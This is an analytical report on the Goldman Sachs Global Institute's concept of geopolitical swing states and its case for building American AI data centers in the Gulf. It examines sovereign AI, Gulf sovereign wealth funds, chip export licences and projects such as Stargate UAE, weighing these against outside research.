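# The Goldman Sachs Global Institute on sovereign AI and the Gulf states' AI ambitions

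## The Institute and its idea of a geopolitical swing state

The Goldman Sachs Global Institute is a unit of the American investment bank Goldman Sachs that analyzes geopolitics, technology and markets for the bank's clients. Jared Cohen and George Lee, both partners at the bank, have led it since its launch in October 2023. Their central idea is that the rivalry between the United States and China has given some other countries, which Cohen calls geopolitical swing states, unusual room to bargain with both. They apply this idea to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have the money, energy and land that AI infrastructure needs, and Cohen argues that the United States should build some of its own AI infrastructure there.

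### The Institute and its clients

Cohen came to Goldman in 2022 from Google, where he ran Jigsaw, a research unit. Before that he worked on the US State Department's policy planning staff. Lee joined the bank in 1994 and had been its co-chief information officer. In July 2022, Banking Dive reported, the bank's chief executive put both in charge of a new Office of Applied Innovation, whose task was to "identify and advance commercial opportunities for the firm".

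The Global Institute followed fifteen months later. The Financial Times, in *Goldman Sachs enters geopolitical advice business*, described the office and the Institute as two units with the same heads, and traced the Institute to the Global Markets Institute, which Goldman formed in 2004. Lee distinguished the two less sharply on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. In the 2025 episode *Goldman's Jared Cohen and George Lee on the Unprecedented Shocks in Geopolitics*, he dated the Institute to about two and a half years earlier, roughly when the office began. Cohen and Lee were still co-heads in July 2026, according to the speakers' biographies for *The New Operating Environment*, a session at CalPERS, California's public pension fund.

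The Institute publishes papers and podcasts, and its heads write opinion articles for outlets such as *Foreign Policy*, *TIME* and the *New York Times*. It holds yearly summits in New York and London and has run simulations for clients, including one on how tension in the Taiwan Strait would affect the chip industry. Cohen told the *Financial Times* that he did not want "another think-tank". On its *Global Institute* page, Goldman Sachs says the purpose is to provide "analysis and commercial opportunities".

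Clients pay nothing for access, so the return has to come from the bank's other business. Cohen acknowledged this on the Bloomberg podcast, saying that governments bring the bank their ambitions for the next three to five years, in AI for example. The Institute draws on the firm's expertise to help them define what they want and then, through investment banking and asset management, "to help them make it happen".

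Gulf governments are among these clients. In 2024, Goldman announced that it would manage a $1 billion account for lending in Asia with Mubadala, a state-owned investment fund in Abu Dhabi (Goldman Sachs, 2024). Under a non-binding agreement the following year, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund would be the anchor investor in new Goldman funds for the region (Goldman Sachs, 2025). Under a much larger agreement with Qatar, a memorandum published in January, the Qatar Investment Authority will aim to commit $25 billion to Goldman's funds and to joint investments, and Goldman will look to advise the state on raising capital, mergers and economic development (Goldman Sachs, 2026). The Qatari fund's chief executive listed AI and digital infrastructure among the sectors in which he expected deals. Two months before the memorandum, Goldman Sachs' *Navigating Tomorrow* (2025) reported on the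 Institute's summits, where Cohen interviewed Qatar's prime minister on stage.

The Institute also pays for some of the platforms where its heads appear. In April 2025 Cohen was the guest on a Foreign Policy podcast about AI and swing states. According to the episode notes, the Institute sponsored the series. Two of the four articles the notes suggest for further reading are by Cohen.

The bank therefore earns money when Gulf states invest abroad and build at home, and a favourable account of their prospects helps it win that work. This is a reason to check the Institute's claims about Gulf capacity against outside evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong. But Cohen has also raised doubts in public. On the bank's podcast *How AI could impact geopolitics* (Goldman Sachs, 2024), he asked how Washington could know that Gulf states holding large AI capacity would still be on its side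 ten years later. The Institute's papers and podcasts carry a notice that the opinions in them may not be those of Goldman Sachs, so this report attributes the views below to Cohen and Lee.

### The definition of May 2023

The idea of a geopolitical swing state predates the Institute and began as business advice. On the podcast *Navigating the new geopolitical and technology landscape* (Goldman Sachs, recorded in March 2023), Cohen divided such countries into three groups: those with capital to deploy, those with something scarce in a supply chain, and those that attract relocating manufacturers. For company boards, Lee said, this meant that new "kingmakers" would emerge and that a firm could no longer rely on one strategy for a whole region.

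Two months later Cohen, in *The rise of geopolitical swing states*, gave the full definition and added a fourth group. In American elections a swing state is one that either party can win and that may decide the result. A geopolitical swing state is a relatively stable country with a global agenda "independent of Washington and Beijing" and with the will and the means to carry it out. It picks its course "on an issue-by-issue basis". It matters to the world economy and the balance of power, but it cannot set the global agenda alone. Cohen's four categories overlap:

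1. Countries with a competitive advantage in a critical part of global supply chains. Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, and Chile has 26 percent of its lithium reserves.
2. Countries well placed for nearshoring, offshoring or friendshoring, which means taking in production that companies move closer to home, to cheaper places or to friendly ones. Vietnam and Mexico are examples.
3. Countries with a disproportionate amount of capital and a willingness to deploy it around the world for strategic ends. Cohen's examples are the Gulf monarchies, Singapore and Norway, a country of 5.4 million people with a fund of more than $1.4 trillion.
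4. Countries with developed economies whose leaders have global visions and pursue them within certain constraints. Germany armed Ukraine and gave up Russian energy, yet kept engagement with China a top priority.

Saudi Arabia shows the overlap, since it has a strategic location, oil and capital. India is Cohen's model case. It moved closer to the West through the Quad, a grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia, and signed new defence and technology agreements with Washington. It also increased its imports from Russia by almost 400 percent despite Western sanctions, and much of the increase was discounted crude oil.

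Cohen calls this conduct multi-alignment and contrasts it with the non-alignment of the Cold War, when a country could join the American side, join the communist bloc or try to stay out of both. He argues that staying out is harder now because economies are more connected, and that dealing with both sides brings more benefit than it did. In *The Future of the Gulf* (2026), a public conversation at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he added that the non-aligned countries banded together, whereas swing states "go it alone". The contrast is too sharp, because India and Egypt took aid from both Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, and Cohen himself, writing with Lee in 2023, had expected swing states to form "innovation blocs" in AI.

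The electoral metaphor was also older than Cohen's paper. In 2012 Daniel Kliman and Richard Fontaine published *Global Swing States*, a report for two American policy institutes, about Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey. All four were democracies with growing economies and important locations, and it was unclear whether they would support the existing international order. Cohen's paper quotes Fontaine on the war in Ukraine but does not mention the report. In Cohen's version, the choice is between two rival powers, and a country need not be a democracy to qualify, so the Gulf monarchies can be included. His list is also much longer, with more than twenty countries in four categories. It omits Turkey, which is perhaps the clearest case of an ally that swings, since it is a NATO member that bought Russian air defences.

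### AI enters the definition

*The generative world order* (Cohen and Lee, December 2023) applied the idea to AI. Cohen and Lee observed that ChatGPT reached leaders in every capital at the same moment. They expected governments and companies to have "a few years at most" to shape the technology before norms and standards hardened and changing course became difficult. The United States and China were the two AI superpowers, but other countries held things that both needed. Goldman's economists estimated that wide adoption could raise world output by nearly $7 trillion over ten years. Achieving that gain would depend on energy, compute, data and models.

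Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI models. It matters because large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, have generally improved as developers used more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 reportedly had a trillion.

Most advanced AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which language models also need. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading GPUs, but the factories are elsewhere. Cohen and Lee put Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production at 90 percent.

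The biggest buyers of GPUs are the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large data centers worldwide. In November 2024 Cohen put their planned capital spending to meet AI demand at up to about $1.1 trillion.

Export controls are US rules that require government permission to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries or buyers. Washington imposed broad controls on sales to China on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Gulf states also need Washington's approval to buy large numbers of the best American chips.

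According to Cohen and Lee, a swing state needs at least one of four capabilities to have power over AI: economic or regulatory weight that shapes innovation elsewhere; a distinctive base of AI technology and talent; leading companies that control a chokepoint in the supply chain; or a clear national strategy, with the will and capital to carry it out. Their profiles suggest an example of each. The European Union, which they treat as a swing bloc, has regulatory weight through its AI Act. Israel has talent, and drew $3.2 billion of private AI investment in 2022. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The UAE has a national strategy and the money to fund it.

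The December paper names eight key countries: the UK, the UAE, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and India. The UAE has its own entry, for a national AI programme that already included its own language models. Saudi Arabia and Qatar appear only later, alongside Norway, as countries whose assets "could make them powerful AI players". The Institute had classed both as general swing states since May because of their capital, but in December they still lacked standing in AI.

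On a Goldman Sachs podcast in November 2024, Cohen named Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE as swing states while discussing where AI data centers should go. By the time he spoke at a Hudson Institute event in April 2026, he had added AI to his definition of a swing state. He listed a distinctive place in the supply chain, flexible capital, appeal for relocated production, leaders with an agenda independent of Washington and Beijing, and several of the "key ingredients necessary for the AI revolution". He said the Gulf countries had nearly all of these, though only some of the countries could attract relocated production.

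The definition changed in two ways between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 a country could qualify under any one category, as Chile could with its lithium, but in 2026 Cohen combined the categories to describe a single region. The fourth category also no longer requires a developed economy, only an independent-minded leader. The definition now fits the Gulf more closely, whose wealthy states hold, by Cohen's figure, 40 percent of the world's $14.2 trillion in sovereign wealth.

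### Countries that hardly swing

Half of the countries on the 2023 AI list are poor examples of swing states. The UK, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States, and Taiwan relies on American arms. On the issue that mattered most for AI, the sale of advanced chip technology to China, Cohen and Lee themselves report that Washington coordinated its controls with the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch did show some independence by waiting about eight months after announcing their controls to start enforcing them, and Chinese companies used that time to stock up on equipment. The delay helped China a good deal, but the Netherlands did not come close to changing sides.

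Cohen's May 2023 paper put Canada, Norway, Sweden, Australia and France in its swing-state categories. In November 2024 he named Canada, the Nordic countries, Australia and France as possible hosts for American AI infrastructure, and said that nobody need worry about their "staying on sides". A report carried by NBC Los Angeles that month described his swing states as countries that have capital, are ready to deploy it and are more likely to swing towards China. Yet in April 2026, when a Hudson Institute host asked him to name the most undervalued swing state, he considered Australia and then chose South Korea.

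The term seems to have two senses. Broadly, a swing state is any country that is not a great power but whose economy gives it leverage. More narrowly, it is a country that might really give China something the United States wants to withhold. The Gulf states fit both senses, while Japan fits only the broad one. Most of what Cohen says about AI and the Gulf depends on the narrow sense, but the long lists of countries are based on the broad one.

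A category this loose is open to the objection that it is useless for prediction. Singapore joined the financial sanctions on Russia while India bought more Russian oil, and Cohen cites both as signs of a multi-aligned world. If siding with Washington, siding against it and waiting all support the idea, a government or an investor cannot use it to predict what a swing state will do next. Cohen also leaves the overall effect open, writing that the rise of these countries may steady or unsettle the international order.

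Cohen's texts do offer a decent reply, since they can be read as describing a bargaining position that exists only under conditions an observer can check. The country must be stable enough to use what it has. Cohen excludes the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has the world's largest cobalt deposits, because of conflict and corruption. The United States and China must also stay short of all-out war, which would make choosing between them a matter of survival rather than preference. On the Goldman Sachs podcast, he added a condition specific to AI. Washington decides who gets the best GPUs, which he said might limit how far the Gulf states could play both sides.

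In general, a country can swing on an issue only while neither great power controls something the country needs and cannot get elsewhere. This claim is more useful than the label "swing state" because it could be proved wrong. It also means that predictions should depend on the inputs a country needs rather than on a list of swing states. The Gulf states' ability to swing on AI therefore depends on how much of what AI requires their governments can buy or build for themselves.

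## How Gulf states turn capital into national AI capacity

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to have AI capacity that it controls or can rely on. Control is the harder standard, because it requires that no foreign company or government can switch the capacity off. No Gulf state meets it, since none of them makes advanced chips. But a government can own some parts of an AI system and rent others. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a consultancy paper partly about the Gulf, therefore treats sovereignty as the ability to decide "layer by layer" what to own, what to diversify and what to trust others with. Six layers are enough to describe the Gulf:

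| Layer | What it includes | Who controls it in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity for chips and cooling | Gulf governments, largely through state-owned oil, gas and power companies |
| Chips | GPUs and the equipment that links them | American designers, Taiwanese factories, and Washington through export licences |
| Data centers | Land, buildings, cooling and networks | State-linked firms such as G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, alongside American hyperscalers |
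| Models | Trained systems that produce text, images or code | Local institutes for the Gulf's own models, American companies for the stronger ones |
| Skills | Researchers, engineers and operators | Nobody fully, since many of the specialists are foreigners who can leave |
| Legal control | Rules on who may use the chips and see the data | Gulf governments and Washington together |

The Gulf is strongest in energy, though AI would strain even its energy supply. Abu Dhabi's planned AI campus has a target capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). At that size, it could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

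Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, did much to popularize the phrase "sovereign AI". He told a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. Winston Ma's *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer Cake* uses Huang's picture of AI as a five-layer cake (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications) to describe what the region's funds, particularly Abu Dhabi's, are buying. The layers do not include law, although buyers need Washington's approval for the sale.

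In their December 2023 profile of the UAE, the Institute's heads, Cohen and Lee, describe the same effort as an "ambitious AI strategy". They use the word sovereignty instead in their profile of the European Union, whose "digital sovereignty" they explain as an effort to control data flows and shape the design and ethics of AI.

### The Institute's account of Gulf money

In 2023, Cohen and Lee described how the UAE had built up its AI capacity. Abu Dhabi appointed the world's first minister of AI in 2017. It also founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and set up training programmes with Oxford. Emirati companies recruited staff from Israel, Indonesia, China and Singapore as part of an investment of more than $10 billion. The country had its own large language models, Falcon and Jais. It had no chip industry, so the state had bought thousands of advanced chips,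 mostly from Western countries. Cohen and Lee thought the UAE might offer smaller powers an alternative to American and Chinese AI, and that a country of 10 million people could affect billions of consumers.

The models are the strongest part of this evidence, because a country that has trained a model can run it without anyone's permission. But they were less independent than the profile suggests. Cohen and Lee describe both Falcon and Jais as Arabic-language models, but Falcon's developers trained its early versions mainly on English text. G42 trained Jais with an American chip company, Cerebras, on a supercomputer in California. The other items on the list, a minister, a university and $10 billion, are inputs. They make good models more likely, but Cohen and Lee do not show how much capacity the money produced.

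In *The New Wealth of Nations*, an essay for *Foreign Policy*, Cohen and Lee (2025) call state-directed funds "instrumental capital" when they are meant both to earn a financial return and to project state power. They argue that such capital is patient and follows the agendas of national leaders at home and abroad. As a result, they write, governments have become some of the most important owners and allocators of capital as well as regulators of markets, and "how countries invest is, increasingly, how they compete".

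The Gulf matters to the essay's argument because its sovereign wealth funds are so large. By the essay's figures, as reported in FEE's *Sovereign Wealth Funds and the West* (2025), about 170 sovereign wealth funds manage $14 trillion, of which Middle Eastern funds hold $5.6 trillion. Forecasts put the Middle Eastern holdings at $8.8 trillion by 2030. Cohen and Lee note that if these funds were a single nation, it would have the third-largest economy in the world.

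The shares match the 40 percent that Cohen gave in April 2026. François-Aïssa Touazi, writing for the French institute IFRI, arrives at nearly the same share from slightly older totals, and adds that Gulf funds held only about $2 trillion ten years earlier. The comparison with a national economy is misleading, however, because it sets accumulated savings against a country's annual output. A fund can spend only a small part of its savings each year without running them down.

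Cohen presented the thesis at the Doha Forum in December 2025. *Doha Forum session spotlights shift to strategic state investment* (Johnson, 2025) reported that he cited the Gulf's funds as an example, alongside American industrial subsidies and China's state-backed companies, and linked such investment to national security and technology leadership. The panel praised Qatar's growing role in finance. Goldman's memorandum with the Qatari fund followed a month later.

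Outside research supports a milder version of the thesis. SWP (2026), a German foreign-policy institute, studied five Saudi, Qatari and Emirati funds and found that the monarchies do turn oil revenue into influence through them, but mostly not by using them as direct tools of foreign policy. Instead, the funds give governments more room to act by investing in fields such as arms, media, sport and new technology and by cooperating with influential partners. On this view, a stake in an AI company does more to bring a Gulf state into partnerships than to give it power over others.

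### Four countries with different needs

Capital alone would make the Gulf states look alike. Speaking at the Hudson Institute in April 2026, Cohen instead distinguished them by their people:

- Saudi Arabia has 35 million inhabitants, so its future depends on raising their skills. Cohen reads its social reforms and giant building projects as a programme for Saudis more than for visitors.
- Qatar has only about 350,000 citizens and a great deal of new infrastructure from the 2022 World Cup. It wants more national champions like Qatar Airways, whose jobs would draw another two to three million residents within five years.
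- The UAE has relied on foreigners most. It offers them stability and a good living, and they keep it ahead as the place where people want to live. Its aim, in Cohen's words, was to become "the world's greatest investor".
- Kuwait created the first sovereign wealth fund in 1953 and then fell behind. Its ruler has since dissolved parliament and begun to redefine who counts as a citizen.

Cohen was describing economic policy in general, but his account also applies to AI. Saudi Arabia has to train a workforce, which is slow, but it would then have many skilled people with reason to stay. The UAE can hire specialists within months and lose them just as quickly. Cohen said the war with Iran was especially hard on the UAE and Qatar because it stopped them from attracting people.

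### Where the money went

The seven main Gulf funds invested a record $126 billion in 2025, according to figures from the data firm Global SWF reported by the blog rupertbumfrey (2026). That was 43 percent of what state-owned investors spent worldwide, and a little over 2 percent of the $5.6 trillion in Cohen and Lee's essay. Mubadala put $12.9 billion into AI and digital businesses, Kuwait's fund $6 billion and Qatar's $4 billion. Together, these investments made up about 18 percent of the Gulf total, not counting any technology spending by the other funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund spent the most of all, $36.2 billion, but EnterpriseAM notes that about 80 percent of this went to buying the video-game company Electronic Arts.

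Much of the AI money also left the region. Sovereign funds worldwide invested $220.4 billion directly in the United States over the 18 months to December 2025, more than in any other country, according to a study reported by Libby George of Reuters. AI was a main reason. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company for AI, backed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. MGX and the Qatari and Omani funds also financed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Qatar's fund joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By July 2026, MGX held shares in all three AI companies, according to the newsletter Aroko. MGX, Kuwait's fund and others also back a partnership that is buying control of the American company Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion, according to the CFA Institute.

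None of these stakes brings AI chips to Abu Dhabi or Doha. A minority shareholder in OpenAI shares in its profits but cannot order it to keep serving the UAE. Yet foreign investment did help the UAE get capacity at home. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE gained access to Nvidia chips and other American technology by agreeing to invest in American data centers and cut its AI ties with China. The investments would go to sites of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. This is much what one would expect from Cohen and Lee's essay, except that the UAE received an export permission in return, which it could not have obtained with money alone.

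### What existed by late 2026

The two countries announced this bargain during President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), builders broke ground on a 1 GW data center, the first part of a 5 GW campus that would be the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, leads the work. The first gigawatt became Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco.

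Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would get the rest. The first approval for G42 was much smaller. In November 2025, six months after the announcement, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts (MW).

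Some chips had already arrived under other licences. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. Amazon also had data centers running in the UAE and Bahrain until Iranian strikes damaged three of them in March 2026. American hyperscalers own both of these clearest examples of working capacity in the Gulf.

Stargate UAE was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times said in September that its first 200 MW was due in 2026, and on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described it as expected that year. That is 4 percent of the announced 5 GW. Six people told Reuters that the government was revising the plan because of the war, and four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. The first phase would go ahead with some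 changes. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Saudi Arabia's programme appears less advanced, judging by public information. The Public Investment Fund backs Humain, which launched in May 2025. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin (2026), in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, that the kingdom plans to become a global leader in AI. In September 2026 the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, "Gulf data center projects go ahead despite the risks of war", 2026). The company plans more than 6 GW of data centre capacity and says it is on schedule. At the price of Stargate UAE, $30 billion per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost $180 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 80 MW. Humain may borrow the rest or find partners.

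In December 2025, before the war, the Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* estimated that the Gulf could take 5 to 10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. The estimate assumed that the chip deals, cheap energy, capital and political commitment would all continue. The Gulf could still reach that share, but claims about its present weight in AI should rest on the 200 MW due rather than the 11 GW planned.

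### One data center, layer by layer

Suppose an Emirati firm owns a 200 MW data center near Abu Dhabi, fills it with Nvidia chips and runs an OpenAI model on them for government offices. This is a simplified version of what the UAE is building. Who could stop such a project?

The UAE controls the land and the electricity, so a foreign government could cut off the power only by going to war. The firm also owns the chips, which the US government cannot easily take back and which would keep working after a dispute. But the US can attach conditions to the export licence, such as limits on who may use the chips, and it can refuse the next order. Nvidia could also stop providing repairs and software updates. Without new chips, the site would fall behind within a few years, because Nvidia releases a faster generation every year or two.

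The model is the weakest point. OpenAI holds its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and could withdraw the service in a day. If OpenAI did so, the firm could switch to Falcon or another model whose weights anyone can download, and the offices would keep working with a less capable system. Some of the alternatives are Chinese, and using them would be hard to reconcile with the UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China.

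Engineers would probably take months to leave, but two countries' laws apply from the start. The UAE's laws apply to the building, while American courts can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even from servers abroad. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which the government developed with G42 and Microsoft, already raises this issue. Rasanah's *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States* describes it as a "unified sovereign cloud" able to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day.

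In a serious dispute, OpenAI would lose one of its many sites. The UAE could lose access to the American model immediately, some of its staff within a year, and the value of its chips over several years, but it would keep the power supply and the buildings.

### Is this capacity or bought dependence?

Critics conclude from such cases that the Gulf is paying to become more dependent. According to Phenomenal World (2026), a journal of political economy, Gulf funds met Silicon Valley's demand for cash after the 2008 financial crisis and helped support an American economy that relies on rising asset prices. The journal argues that these investments drew the region into a system that American technology giants dominate, and that the Nvidia chip deals continue the pattern because the Gulf supplies money and energy while the most valuable layers of the technology stay American.

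A related complaint is that the phrase "sovereign AI" mainly helps companies that sell chips. If every government needs its own AI, Nvidia gains dozens of state customers that might otherwise have rented computing from a hyperscaler. Chips are also the part of AI that these customers are least able to make themselves. The complaint about the phrase is fair, but a seller's interest in an idea does not make it a bad purchase, and governments also buy fighter jets they could not build.

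Supporters of the Gulf programmes reply that full control is the wrong standard, because even the United States depends on Taiwan for its most advanced chips. Partial control is still useful because a state with its own site, a stock of chips and a usable local model can keep essential services running while it looks for another supplier, which a state that rents everything from abroad cannot do. The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington (AGSI) adds that Gulf leaders want to be "co-creators" who build research centers and domestic champions and eventually export their own AI products. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, spoke of AI services as a possible Emirati export.

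The resilience argument is convincing, and it favours spending on the less glamorous layers of AI. A dollar spent on local engineers or a decent Arabic model reduces dependence more than a dollar spent on another Nvidia chip, because Washington can cut off chips but cannot take back a trained workforce. The bargaining-power argument is less convincing so far. The UAE has promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, but the largest facility it was to receive in return was still unfinished in October 2026. Its leverage should grow if American companies come to run important work at Gulf sites they could not quickly replace.

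## The case for building American AI data centers in the Gulf

Cohen set out what the United States would gain from such sites in "The Next AI Debate Is About Geopolitics", an article for *Foreign Policy* in October 2024, and on a Goldman Sachs podcast the following month. Unlike the location of oil, the location of data centers is a choice, and Cohen wants Washington to treat it as foreign policy, an approach he calls data center diplomacy. He summarized the article for Goldman's clients, and the website ZeroHedge printed the summary in *Geopolitics Of AI Infrastructure Becomes Next Debate* (2024). Under this policy, American officials and companies would look for able, willing and trusted partner countries, pool public and private money, and deal with security and privacy risks early.

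The argument has four steps:

1. Demand for AI computing is growing faster than the United States can build. It has about 3,000 of the world's 8,000 data centers, and less than 3 percent of their space is vacant. Many of them serve ordinary cloud computing, and converting them for AI is too expensive or impractical. The country would need at least 35 GW of additional power.
2. To keep its lead, the United States therefore needs an "overflow option" abroad. In November 2024 Cohen gave it 12 to 18 months to decide where.
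3. Three groups of countries could provide the overflow, and each has a flaw. Democracies such as Canada, the Nordic countries, Australia and France are loyal, but they have the same local fights over power as the United States and a poor record of building quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia have cheap power but would probably let China use the capacity. The Gulf has energy, land, capital and ambitious governments.
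4. The Gulf can build fastest, but Washington cannot be sure that its governments will still be on the American side in ten years.

Cohen guessed that the outcome would be a mix of the democracies and the Gulf, "biased towards the Middle East". He called none of the options a panacea. He is more cautious in his client summary than on the podcast. In the summary, he acknowledges that more efficient chips, natural gas and nuclear power could ease the shortage at home, and he calls for "prudent risk assessments" in the Gulf.

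### Does the United States need an overflow?

The number of data centers is a weak measure of AI computing capacity, because a small server hall and a giant AI campus each count as one. The United States has 38 percent of the world's data centers. But it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute.

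Cohen asks for 35 GW of power, which is about 70 percent of the round-the-clock generating capacity the United States added between 2000 and 2023 (about 50 GW, by one estimate in the Carnegie paper). New power sources that joined the American grid in 2023 had waited an average of five years to connect.

In May 2025, just before President Trump's visit to the Gulf, two of the same Carnegie researchers had called this worry about energy "overblown" in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). They blamed the shortage largely on permits, which American officials could issue faster, and said companies could also find energy in Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway. They added that AI companies were racing to buy every chip they could find, so chips sold to Gulf firms would leave fewer for American firms. Even if only American companies built in the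 Gulf, each would feel pressure to follow its rivals to cheap energy and capital.

The disagreement is about whether chips or power are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, a data center in Abu Dhabi adds nothing to total computing capacity, because its chips would otherwise run in Texas. If power is scarcer, those chips might otherwise sit unused. By 2026 the evidence favoured Cohen. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said power was his company's biggest problem, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues now wrote that the United States "cannot build the AI future alone".

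Local politics also developed as Cohen expected. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes county moratoriums in force and bipartisan bills for statewide ones. In February 2026, Cohen wrote in his *TIME* essay *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China* that state and local rules could impede federal plans, and that "with holdups at home", investors were looking abroad, including to the Gulf.

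But Cohen's deadline was too tight. When his 18 months ran out in May 2026, very little new capacity was running in the Gulf, and in June Phillips-Robins and colleagues still described the United States as dominating construction. Developers had found ways around the grid, mainly by installing gas turbines on site. The first 147 MW at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, came online after 13 months. Turbines will not solve the problem for long, since a leading manufacturer has sold out through 2028. Flexible grid use may be a better remedy. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could together accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if these cut their use of the grid 1 percent of the time.

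Cohen also mistakenly said on the podcast that China was investing $6.1 billion in data center hubs "around the world" under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. NBC Los Angeles' *Goldman Institute calls for 'data center diplomacy'*, a CNBC report on his article, correctly calls it a national initiative. The programme moves computing from China's crowded east to its western provinces, which have more land and power, so it is poor evidence of a race for foreign hosts. If anything, it shows China placing extra computing capacity at home, much as American developers do when they choose Texas over California.

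### How much faster is the Gulf?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW AI data center over twelve years of operation in each of ten countries, including only one Gulf state, the UAE. In the United States, such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and each year of delay costs about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs less, $441 million, because chips and other computing equipment dominate the budget. So cheap energy, the usual argument for the Gulf, matters less than how soon a site can open.

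On speed the UAE does come first, but only just. The authors estimate that a large project there takes 22 months from approval to running chips, against 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the effects of the war with Iran, which the authors modelled separately:

| Scenario | Assumptions for the UAE | Value of the site compared with the US |
|---|---|---|
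| No war | 22 months to first operation | 3.5% higher, best of the ten countries |
| Short war | 6 months' delay, 10% higher construction costs, war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year | About 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 12 months' delay, 20% higher construction costs, war insurance at 1% a year | About 7.8% lower, sixth of ten |

The paper calls the war estimates highly uncertain, and it may understate the cost of insurance in the UAE. It cites an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At that rate, an owner who insured a whole site would pay five to ten times what the scenarios assume.

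Even the peacetime advantage is small. In the same model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5 percent, so a company should care more about finding customers than about choosing between Texas and Abu Dhabi. Companies may have been drawn to the Gulf more by its money, which already backs several leading AI developers, than by its sites.

### The other possible hosts

Cohen's criticism of the democracies is fair in some cases. South Korea, which his client summary lists as a key partner, needs about 40 months to open a large site. The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for AI "Gigafactories" by June 2025, but construction had not begun a year later. Finland and Canada, however, rank just behind the UAE and the United States in the Carnegie model, and their loyalty is not in doubt. Cohen's summary also leaves out India, his leading example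 of a swing state, which ranks fifth and would rise to second if it could build sites a year faster.

The Gulf could not absorb the whole overflow. Running 35 GW continuously would take about 307 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than a third of what all the Gulf countries generated in 2023. Gulf sites are also too far from users in East Asia for services that need an instant response, and they cannot satisfy laws that require data to stay in another country.

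The Gulf is better placed to serve nearby regions. Mohammed Soliman (2025), of the Middle East Institute, argued in *Foreign Policy* that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could use American technology to run AI services for emerging markets in Asia and Africa. He warned that if Washington turned these willing partners away out of suspicion, it would create "a vacuum that China will be quick to fill". That is doubtful for now, because China does not make enough advanced chips for its own use. The argument is stronger over ten years, because by then China may have chips to export, and a Gulf government that Washington had refused would have good reason to buy them.

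### Loyalty and conduct

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that the Gulf states are on the American side even now. China is the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner, and the two countries' air forces have exercised together in Xinjiang. Saudi Arabia sells more oil to China than to anyone else and is a dialogue partner of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group that China leads. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also call it revealing that Beijing did not protest when G42 cut its ties with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei in 2023. This is weak evidence, though, because China may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a good customer.

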